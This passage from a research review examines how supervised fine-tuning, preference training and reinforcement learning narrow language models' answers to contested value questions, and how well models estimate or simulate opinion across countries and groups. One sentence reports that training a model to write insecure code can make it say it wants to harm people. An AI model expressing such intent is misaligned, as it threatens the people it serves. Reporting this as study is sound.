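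The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100, and ten models scored below zero, which means they did worse than a uniform guess. The top models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes and worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, perhaps because post-training discourages them from expressing such views.

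Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, but much more steeply for post-trained models than for base models. Between 3 and 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5's base models rose from 8.8 to 13.3, while the post-trained versions rose from −12.0 to 27.6. In two families, the largest base model scored lower than a smaller one. Gemma 3 fell from 7.7 at 12 billion parameters to 5.5 at 27 billion, and Llama 3.1 fell from 4.1 at 8 billion to 1.2 at 70 billion.

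The drop for Llama may come from reduced numerical precision. To save memory, the researchers stored the 70-billion-parameter model at 4-bit precision and smaller base models at 8-bit. In a check on a small Llama assistant, 4-bit precision increased the distance from people's answers by 0.01 compared with 16-bit. That is about three points on the SimBench scale, which would be enough to explain the drop. Even so, the clearest evidence in SimBench that size helps comes from post-trained models' estimates of what people think, not from the models' own answers.

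Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions, grouping the questions by how divided people were. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Above that, post-training lowered the scores.

On a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24. Many contested value questions divide people more evenly than this, including the invented question about caring for parents, so they fall in the range where post-training did harm. An average over a general survey can hide this harm. In Liu and colleagues' World Values Survey questions, for instance, people's average entropy was close to the crossover.

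However, the base models' advantage on divided questions may be weak evidence of what they had learned. A uniform guess would have the same advantage, since it does best where people are most evenly split. The base models' overall scores, none higher than 15.9, show that most were not much better than a uniform guess. Post-trained models made larger errors on the most divided questions, but this doesn't establish that they had lost information about human disagreement, since they may have moved away from a uniform guess that happened to be right.

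### Why SimBench's two effects are hard to separate

Post-training can help a model follow the question and also narrow its answers. Hu and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They fitted one equation to predict the entropy of a model's distribution from whether the model was post-trained, and another to predict its score from both that entropy and whether it was post-trained. The equations controlled for the model family, the dataset and how divided people were.

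Post-training lowered normalised entropy by about 0.11, and each full unit of entropy corresponded to 15.6 more points. The indirect effect through lower entropy was therefore −1.74 points, calculated from the unrounded figures. The direct effect was +6.46 points, so the total gain was 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the direct effect comes from better instruction-following and a better grasp of the group that the prompt describes.

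But the researchers measured base models by token probabilities and post-trained models by the percentages they wrote, so the comparison changes both the training and the measurement method. The 6.46 points therefore include any gain from estimating percentages instead of answering the question.

That gain is probably large. Every post-trained model the researchers tested did worse when they read its token probabilities than when it wrote percentages, and many scored far below zero. Post-training would therefore look much more harmful if both base and post-trained models were read by token probabilities. The indirect effect of −1.74 points may also understate how much post-training narrows a model's own answers, because it uses the entropy of written percentages. In Liu and colleagues' study, post-trained models wrote percentages that were far more spread out than their answers.

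Hu and colleagues attribute the harm to the direction of the KL divergence. Pre-training heavily penalises a model for missing an answer that people give. Reward training uses the opposite direction, which penalises a model for putting probability where the target has little, and penalises missing answers less. This may well matter for long replies, but with two lettered options a model can represent any split, so it doesn't have to drop either answer. In the parental-care example, the model reached 98.6% because the reward and weak penalty together made 98.6% the target.

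Further training doesn't always narrow the spread of a model's answers. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on human choices in psychology experiments. At 70 billion parameters, it scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary assistant. The assistant did best where people agreed, while Centaur did better where they were more divided. Centaur learned from the varied choices of many people, which suggests that what a model is trained on matters more than whether it gets further training.

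### Which stage narrows answers most

Post-training often has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example replies. Preference training, often with DPO, teaches it to favour the replies that raters or another model preferred. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model, usually for answers that software can check, such as solutions to maths problems. On present evidence, supervised fine-tuning removes the most variety from replies to value-laden prompts.

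*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model's Instruct version answers directly, while its Think version writes out its reasoning first. Each checkpoint replied 16 times to each of 500 prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. The researchers converted the replies into vectors that represent their meaning and measured the average distance between pairs. A distance of zero means that all the replies have the same meaning, and a distance near 1 means that they are very different.

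| Checkpoint | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| After preference training | 0.096 | 0.089 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.090 | 0.091 |

By the end of supervised fine-tuning, Instruct had lost 65% of the base model's variety and Think had lost 75%. Preference training removed another 11% of the original variety from Instruct and 3% from Think, and reinforcement learning made little difference to either.

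The training data are a likely explanation. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy penalty as pre-training, so it should reproduce the spread of its examples. Think's examples were 2.3 million replies from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, but its developers started its supervised fine-tuning from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost most of the variety. Instruct's figure of 0.141 is therefore a partial recovery from 0.100, and we can't tell from it how much fine-tuning the base model directly on a broader set of examples would have narrowed its answers.

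Across all 15 of the study's tasks, preference training removed more variety where more remained. It removed an average of 23% of the original variety from Instruct but only 4% from Think. Karouzos and colleagues also cite earlier work that traced the loss to different stages, including DPO in story writing and the reward stage in other creative tasks. These findings may be compatible, since a stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left.

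The developers also made versions of Olmo 3 by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. These versions kept 90% to 98% of the base model's variety on PRISM, even though the training did not penalise moving away from it. The rewards for several versions concerned mathematics, code or following precise instructions, so they did little to favour one opinion over another. In the formula, replies with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Training for reward therefore need not narrow the answers to value questions unless the reward distinguishes between them.

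Variety of text is an imperfect measure of variety of opinion. Base models sometimes go off topic, and replacing those replies with sensible ones reduces the measured variety. On PRISM, an AI judge preferred the final assistants' replies to the base model's more than 80% of the time. For tasks with an answer key, Karouzos and colleagues could check how much of the narrowing remained among correct replies. Between 57% and 64% of it remained on mathematics, but less than 10% on one programming test. Value questions have no answer key, so nobody can run the same check on them.

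Two replies can also use similar wording but reach opposite conclusions. On a separate measure of contradiction, Think's replies to the same PRISM prompt still tended to contradict each other, while Instruct's did not. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of positions or just inconsistency.

### Following opinions through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured opinions more directly. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, opposing or being neutral towards the topic, and its labels matched human checks on 92% of a sample.

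Supervised fine-tuning set the mix of opinions early, and the mix depended on the training examples. With WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with an assistant, the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's replies on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and replies, the neutral share hardly changed and the supportive share rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the leanings of the examples, as 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca replies were supportive. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views.

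Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed opinions less. The preferred and rejected replies in these datasets mostly differed in style and took similar positions, so the data did little to favour one side. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, but on one dataset, for example, a method called SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

They then wrote 9,453 pairs of replies that took opposite sides and marked the same side as better in every pair. When this was the supportive side, DPO shifted the smallest Llama model towards supporting immigration by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. SimPO shifted it by 0.15, and PPO, which uses a separate reward and an explicit penalty, did not shift it. Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions greatly if the data consistently favour one side, but the size of the change depends heavily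 on the method.

With PPO, a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts, as the formula predicts. With DPO, however, the researchers report larger shifts at higher values of b, the opposite of what the formula predicts for a fully trained model. One possible reason is that b also scales the size of DPO's updates, so a short training run may change the model more when b is higher.

Bhatia and colleagues averaged over all the questions on a topic, so their results can't directly show which stage makes answers most one-sided. A model that supported immigration in every reply to half the questions and opposed it in every reply to the rest would appear evenly divided. The study is better evidence about where a model's leanings come from.

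Results from older OpenAI models also suggest that preference training can have a larger effect than it did in Olmo 3. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on examples of good replies and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, text-davinci-002 scored 0.76 with political moderates and text-davinci-003 scored 0.71, and only text-davinci-003 collapsed so clearly onto the most common views of certain groups. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is a reason not to apply Olmo 3's results to every assistant. Commercial developers rarely release the checkpoints needed to test this directly.

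Nor do these studies show whether each stage narrows answers more in larger models. Karouzos and colleagues tested only one size. SimBench includes three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series, but it measures how well the post-trained versions estimate people's answers:

| Checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
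| After supervised fine-tuning | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After DPO | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Final assistant | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

Scores fell after supervised fine-tuning at every size, although part of the drop could come from the switch to written percentages. The later rows all use the same method. DPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points but raised the two larger models' scores by 30 and 9 points, and the last stage changed little. Preference training seems to have helped the two larger models estimate human opinion, which is separate from its effect on the spread of their own answers.

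### Reasoning before answering

In SimBench, giving models more time to reason made almost no difference to how well they estimated people's answers, though it might be expected to help them notice that a question has more than one defensible answer. Increasing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high raised its score from 27.8 to 29.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 and left DeepSeek-V3's at about 33.

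Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning is a poor match for the quick, rule-of-thumb judgments people often make, but they did not test this explanation. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. The result concerns estimated distributions, so it can't show whether reasoning makes a model's own answers more or less one-sided.

Karouzos and colleagues made Olmo 3's Think model skip its reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply. The variety of its replies to PRISM prompts rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, about a quarter of the base model's 0.408. The model had not learned to answer this way, and its accuracy on difficult mathematics fell sharply, so the test is somewhat artificial. But if written reasoning had been the main cause of the narrowing, removing it should have restored much more of the variety.

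## Do models know how divided people are when their own answers do not show it?

Assistants that give nearly the same answer every time to a contested value question can often estimate fairly well how people divide on it. In the parental-care example, the model answered "agree" 97 times out of 100 but estimated that 60% of the country would agree. The actual figure was 55%, and the model would only have to write that number once to estimate it correctly. For its own answers to match the public, it would have to choose "agree" in 55 conversations out of 100 and "disagree" in the other 45, with no record of its answers in other conversations.

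Researchers also simulate respondents by telling a model to answer as a particular person, such as a retired Republican woman with a college degree. They repeat this for many different people and count the answers. These answers aren't the model's own opinions, but they raise the same difficulty, because the spread of opinion has to come from many separate choices.

### How close the estimates come

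Meister and colleagues asked five post-trained models to represent groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey of how likely people were to read each of 235 books. These are the average total variation distances from the groups' real answers for two of the models:

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
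| Written percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities after adjusting the temperature | 0.273 | 0.469 |

A uniform guess, which uses no information about opinion, has a distance of 0.363. The unadjusted token probabilities did worse than that, and the written percentages did better. Part of the difference between the first two rows is noise, because 30 answers drawn at random from the real distribution would still be 0.115 away from it on average. The averages also include prompts that showed the model five similar questions with the group's real percentages, which makes the task easier than estimating opinion from the question alone.

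On OpinionQA and the books, crowd workers' guesses about how the groups had answered were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's smaller error reassuring, because people are poor at guessing what their political opponents think, and few social scientists would accept such guesses in place of a survey.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap on 100 OpinionQA questions. They had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, with characteristics from a Pew survey. The combined answers were 0.46 away from the public's, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for percentages. The simulated people's answers hardly varied. When the researchers asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times,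 all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases. Using the characteristics of the people who had actually answered each question did not help. The simulated people did worst on the 27 value questions that divided the public most, with an average distance of 0.50.

Jang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.008) between GPT-4o's errors when it estimated public opinion and its errors when it simulated respondents on the same questions. Even on the 25 questions where its estimates were worst, they were closer to the public's answers (a distance of 0.34) than its simulated respondents were (0.49). These results suggest that the model's poor simulations on some questions are not explained by a lack of information about public opinion.

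A flat guess can also score well, so a stronger test is whether a model's estimates spread out more when people disagree more. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. Respondents were divided into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. The spread of the model's estimates followed the spread of the groups' answers fairly closely, though it was slightly too wide on average.

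They also had GPT-4o-mini answer 20 times as a member of each group, justifying each answer. These answers were far too uniform, and their average error in spread was ten times that of the estimates. The estimates were closer to the group's actual answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The exceptions included questions on which nearly everyone in a group agreed, so giving the same answer 20 times was almost right.

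The estimates may be accurate partly because GPT-4o-mini's training text included published survey results. The survey data came out in March 2023, and the training text runs to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the text included results for each of the 20 groups, but they can't rule it out. A model that recalled a published table would still have information about how people divide, but its accuracy would be a poor guide to how well it could estimate opinion on a question nobody has polled.

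### Flat estimates and mismatched answers

Models tend to overestimate how divided people are, even though their own answers are less divided than people's. On the World Values Survey, the estimates that Liu and colleagues collected from three post-trained models were slightly more spread out than people's answers, while the models' own answers were much less spread out. On a question with two options, the average entropies would correspond to a split of about 78/22 among people, between 74/26 and 71/29 in the models' estimates, and between 89/11 and at least 97/3 in their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B had by far the most concentrated answers of the three, but its estimates were about as spread out as those of the other two.

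When the prompt asked for the view of a typical person from a given country, the model's most likely answer also differed from the top option in its own estimate of that country's answers on 37% of questions. A model could therefore write that "agree" is the most common answer in a country, then choose "disagree" when asked to reply as a typical person from there. Some of these mismatches are minor, since the top two options in a flat estimate may be only a point or two apart, but the 37% figure counts them the same as clear disagreements.

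Neither method was clearly better at picking the most popular option. On a scale where 1 is an exact match and nearby options earn partial credit, the models' top answers scored 0.75 to 0.81 and the top options in their estimates scored 0.77 to 0.81. The estimates were closer to people's answers overall because their spread was more realistic.

Liu and colleagues propose combining the two distributions:

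D = w × A + (1 − w) × E

The combined distribution is D = wA + (1 − w)E, where A is the model's answer distribution, E is its estimate of how people answer, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is chosen to keep D close to E, with a penalty whenever the top option in D isn't the model's own top answer. Suppose a model answers "disagree" 90% of the time but estimates that 60% of people agree. With w = 0.25, D puts 47.5% on "agree" and 52.5% on "disagree". Its top option matches the model's, and its spread is close to the estimate's.

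Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the combined distribution had the same top option as the model's answers 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the estimates alone. But the average distance from people's answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The combined distribution's average entropy was 0.73, close to the human figure of 0.75. Averaging a distribution that is too concentrated with one that is too flat usually gives something in between, so the close match in entropy is less impressive than it looks.

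The combined distribution may be a useful summary of a model, but users never see it. The model in the example still answers "disagree" nine times out of ten. The estimate would be better for predicting what people think.

### Base models as respondents, assistants as estimators

Post-training seems to make models worse at simulating respondents and, in most cases, better at estimating the distribution of their answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three base models and their post-trained versions on both tasks, which they call emulation and estimation, using their 59 questions about economic inequality. The table shows the average total variation distance from the answers of the American public and six groups within it. A uniform guess scores 0.271.

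| Model | Simulated respondents, base | Simulated respondents, post-trained | Estimates, base | Estimates, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 to get more variety from the post-trained models' simulated respondents. All three models still did much worse than their base models, and worse than a uniform guess. On average, two replies by the same post-trained model to the same question shared 14% to 24% of their two-word phrases, compared with 2% or less for the base models.

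The base models did better as survey respondents, but still not very well. Two of them barely differed from a uniform guess by this measure, although all three did better when the researchers took the order of the options into account. Between 13% and 21% of their replies didn't fit any survey option.

The base models also understated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Protestants, making them about 70% as large as in people's answers. The post-trained models overstated these differences, making them about twice as large as in people's answers. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups were most alike.

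Post-training made estimates more accurate for Qwen and the larger Olmo model but slightly less accurate for the smaller Olmo model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most accurate estimates, with a distance of 0.142, about half that of a uniform guess. Anthropic hasn't released the base model behind it, so nobody outside the company can check how much post-training contributed.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo assistant was better than the 7-billion-parameter one at estimating how people divide, but worse at reproducing that division when it simulated respondents. From the smaller assistant to the larger, the distance of the estimates fell from 0.285 to 0.185, while the distance of the simulated respondents rose from 0.372 to 0.427. Two models from one family can't establish a trend with scale. The smaller model is also Olmo 3 and the larger is Olmo 3.1, so differences in post-training could account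 for some or all of the change.

The larger assistant was better at estimating almost entirely because of prompts that named a group. For Americans in general, the two assistants' estimates were about equally accurate, at 0.175 and 0.170. For the six groups, the average distance was 0.304 for the smaller assistant and 0.188 for the larger. So the smaller assistant seems to have had about as much information about the public as a whole but to have been worse at adjusting its estimates for particular groups.

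### Why answers and estimates come apart

Post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer replies. This loss of variety ruins a set of simulated respondents, but it need not harm a model's estimate of how divided people are, because a single reply can describe the division. A model that writes "60% agree, 40% disagree" every time may still be nearly right.

Jang and colleagues demonstrated this with tasks that involve no opinions. When they told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 conversations. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B in all 200, so it always picked the option with the higher percentage. When they asked for 20 choices in a single reply, the lists came within 0.05 of the right proportions. But the choices appeared in nearly the same order every time, so the model was arranging them to fit the proportions rather than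 drawing at random.

Written reasoning did not solve the problem. In one version, the researchers told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then choose A if it was below 0.7. Its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A.

Five other assistants could also write accurate lists but varied in how well they made single choices. With the 70/30 instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the more likely option, while GPT-5.4 chose it 77% of the time. Severe concentration on one option is therefore common in post-trained models but not inevitable.

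Post-training appears to cause much of the failure to follow stated proportions. In OLMo 2, the average distance from the proportions in the prompt was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, but they measured the meaning of replies to open questions, not the ability to follow stated proportions. Jang and colleagues also added different fractions of the weight difference between Qwen2.5's base and post-trained versions to the base model. The distance was 0.198 with none of the difference, 0.291 with half and 0.459 with all of it. Extra training on code did not increase the distance.

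Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation, based on a theory of what assistants are. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many kinds of character from its training text, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, an assistant that answers as a Republican may be producing the Assistant's impression of a Republican, whereas a base model draws more directly on text by Republicans. Simulating everyone through the same character would make the answers less varied. The Assistant would still be good at estimating how divided people are, since a helpful assistant asked for percentages will use whatever information is available.

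Marks and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for their general theory. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it say it wants to harm people, as if the training had selected a malicious character. But this evidence isn't about survey answers, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training reduces the entropy of a model's replies without involving any character. This could explain the exaggerated differences between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each option's share before rescaling, changes these figures to 69% and 31%. The gap grows from 20 points to 38, close to the doubling in the post-trained models' answers. The effect reverses when both groups lean strongly the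 same way. Groups at 95% and 85% would move to 99.7% and 97%, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to less than 3.

Sharpening can't be the whole explanation, because it never changes which option is on top. Liu and colleagues found cases where a model's answers and its estimates had different top options. Near-ties and a preference for certain letters could produce some of these mismatches, but it is unclear whether they could produce all of them.

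Meister and colleagues' results suggest that sharpening matters more in some models than in others. Adjusting the temperature closed about 86% of the gap between GPT-4's token probabilities and its written percentages, but only about 10% of the gap for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4's probabilities seem to have contained much the same information as its written percentages, in an exaggerated form, while most of Llama's gap seems to have had another cause.

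The single-character theory remains possible, but the tasks with A and B show that answers can collapse when the model isn't simulating anyone. To test the theory, researchers would need to check whether the people a model simulates share the Assistant's internal features.

### What a larger model improves

Estimating how people divide is a factual task that can be checked against survey results. We would expect larger models to do better at it, as they do on other factual questions, and most of the evidence suggests that they do. But better estimates are not evidence that a model's own answers have become less one-sided. In the Olmo comparison, researchers would conclude that scale helps if they measured only estimates, and the opposite if they measured only simulated respondents.

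Published scores don't always make clear which of the two they describe. For example, the scores that Hu and colleagues found to rise steeply with size in post-trained models describe estimates. So do the scores in Liu and colleagues' earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). That study used written percentages to represent the models' opinions because Meister and colleagues had found that these percentages matched people best.

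Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, asked eleven models survey questions without describing any respondent. They found no consistent relation between a model's size and how far its answers were from people's. Among Qwen3 assistants with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the distance rose with size on immigration (0.304, 0.326, 0.408) and fell on religion (0.540, 0.500, 0.474).

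Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, also found mixed effects of model size when they had eight post-trained models answer as 1,144 invented people. On 131 ethical scenarios with five possible ratings, they calculated how many ratings each model effectively used, from 1 if all the simulated people gave the same rating to 5 if every rating was equally common. Qwen3-32B's ratings were somewhat more varied than Qwen3-4B's, with an average of 1.83 compared with 1.20. But Llama-3.1-8B averaged 2.99, which suggests that size was not the main influence. The simulated people's politics accounted for at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral ratings. On a personality test, the larger Qwen model exaggerated the differences between people with high and low levels of a trait about three times as much as the smaller one did. The study had no human ratings of the scenarios,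 so it can't show which model's spread was closest to people's.

A model can get better at estimating the spread of human answers without getting worse at simulating those answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark of behavioural science tasks, found that models whose simulated answers matched people's well also tended to estimate accurately, although most general-purpose models were better at estimating. The main exceptions were models trained specifically on human behaviour. Centaur-70B, for example, came second at reproducing the spread of human answers and last at estimating it.

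## Is the mismatch the same for every country and social group?

No, models represent some countries and groups much more accurately than others. When they answer as members of a group, they also usually make those members look more alike than they are. These are separate errors, and training that reduces one can make the other worse.

### Two ways to misrepresent a country

Suppose 60% of a country's people agree that adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and 40% disagree. A researcher describes 100 residents to a model and asks it to answer as each of them. One model answers "agree" 98 times and "disagree" twice, which matches the majority view but is 38 too few "disagree" answers. Another model answers "agree" 45 times and "disagree" 55 times. Its total variation distance from the public is 0.15, compared with 0.38 for the first model, even though it gets the majority view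 wrong.

The first model makes the country's people look too alike, while the second gets the country's average opinion wrong. Dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers can reveal the first error. This spread ratio is 1 when the model's answers vary as much as people's and 0 when every simulated person answers identically. It is 0.29 for the first model and 1.02 for the second.

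Scoring a model on how many individuals' answers it guesses correctly can reward it for ignoring disagreement within a country. If 60% of residents agree with a statement, the rest disagree, and the model knows only which country they live in, it will be right 60% of the time by answering "agree" for everyone. If it instead answers "agree" for 60 of every 100 residents, chosen at random, and "disagree" for the other 40, it will match the public's actual split but be right only 52% of the time on average.

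### The first global comparison

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that the default answers from their Anthropic assistant were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They thought this was probably because most of its training text was in English and most of its human feedback came from North Americans. But the amount of feedback training had little effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, so the feedback may not have been the main cause.

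When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers generally became most similar to that country's, but the shift could be too large. Although about 31% of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, the assistant gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked about a Russian. When asked about a Russian, it also gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. The assistant's distribution was therefore still one-sided after Russia was named, as it had been by default.

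Changing the language helped less. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers still weren't closest to those of people who mainly speak these languages. 57% of people in Turkey said the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest. The assistant chose this answer when asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, but defended free speech when asked the question in Turkish.

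### Which populations recent assistants match

Recent assistants can estimate many countries' average values fairly well. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for percentages on World Values Survey questions and placed the results for 40 countries on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise tolerance, participation and quality of life.

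The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the prompt named no country, the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from each country's true position, so placing every country at the centre would have been more accurate. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The average error by country ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also had some of the five largest errors.

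The models mostly kept countries as far apart as they really are. Their estimates were significantly too close together in only three of eight comparisons, two for Claude and one for Qwen. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that earlier models put nearly all countries near the middle of each scale. The two studies used different measures, so the difference may not be due to better models. Daryani and colleagues also compared only national averages, which can be right even if the estimated percentages understate disagreement within each country.

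Naming a country in a prompt may help less when its people's answers are already close to the model's default. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that prompts about Britain, Canada and the United States often changed models' answers without bringing them much closer to those of people in these countries. Models handled large differences between countries better than small ones.

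*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' answers with public opinion in India, Sri Lanka, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The researchers put Pew survey questions to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B, in English and 11 Asian languages. They read each model's answer distribution from its token probabilities and used three measures to compare it with people's answers.

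On the measure based on Wasserstein distance, where 100% is a perfect match, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones. Gemini scored 94.6% and 89.9%. The researchers conclude that models represent religious views especially badly, but their other results only weakly support this. GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religious ones. Both models also had slightly lower Jensen–Shannon divergence on religious questions, which indicates a closer match.

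The benefit of using local languages also depended on the measure. Asking Gemma 3 about Sri Lanka in Sinhala instead of English lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.47 to 0.32, but the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. Asking Llama 3.2 about Taiwan in Chinese instead of English lowered the divergence from 0.88 to 0.81 and left the Hellinger distance at 0.86, so the model was very far from public opinion in either language.

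The mismatch also differs between social groups within countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten assistants with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each assistant every question 20 times and compared its most common answer with each respondent's. The assistants agreed more with people who had more education, higher incomes and less religious commitment. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims, the religious group with the lowest agreement. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger, at 0.090.

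Differences in population make-up did not explain the national gaps, which hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to have a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. For each model, country alone explained at least about as much of the variation in individuals' agreement with the model as 15 social characteristics combined. For most models, country mattered less on a subset of questions about basic personal values, in which respondents rated, for example, how much they resembled a described person.

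These agreement scores are a poor guide to overconfidence, because they use only the model's most common answer. A model can also score well by cautiously choosing the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large both tended to do this, and they had the highest scores on the questions that all ten models answered.

### Answering as a member of a group

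When a model answers as many different people, it usually understates the variety within each group. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this on 10,000 answers from 12 countries to six World Values Survey questions. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including their age, religion, trust in others and general values. Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of post-training that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3, then trained the assistant further on survey answers.

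| Checkpoint | Individual answers guessed correctly | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After further training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The base model's answers varied too much. Supervised fine-tuning halved their spread but barely improved accuracy. Training on survey answers then reduced the spread again, so the model represented disagreement within each country less well, but it estimated each country's opinion more accurately and its answer distributions moved closer to people's.

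The loss varied widely between countries. After the survey training, the spread ratio was 0.70 to 0.87 for the countries that Ziaei classes as Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and 0.11 to 0.60 for the others, with Nigeria lowest. On a two-option question that divided people 60/40, a ratio of 0.11 would mean that about 3 in every 1,000 simulated people chose the minority answer, instead of 400. Nigeria's figure comes from only six questions, so it is a rough estimate. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 hardly helped. It changed 3.7% of the model's answers and raised the overall ratio from 0.50 to 0.51.

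Training on survey answers can also make simulated people from different countries look alike. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey responses from 14 countries. The models' answers became closer to those of the people they simulated, but differed much less between countries. On a measure of these differences, real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterward. Real people used an average of 3.61 options per question, while the trained models used little more than one. *PLURAL* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect, in which preference training for particular countries moved models in the right directions but made the differences between countries too small.

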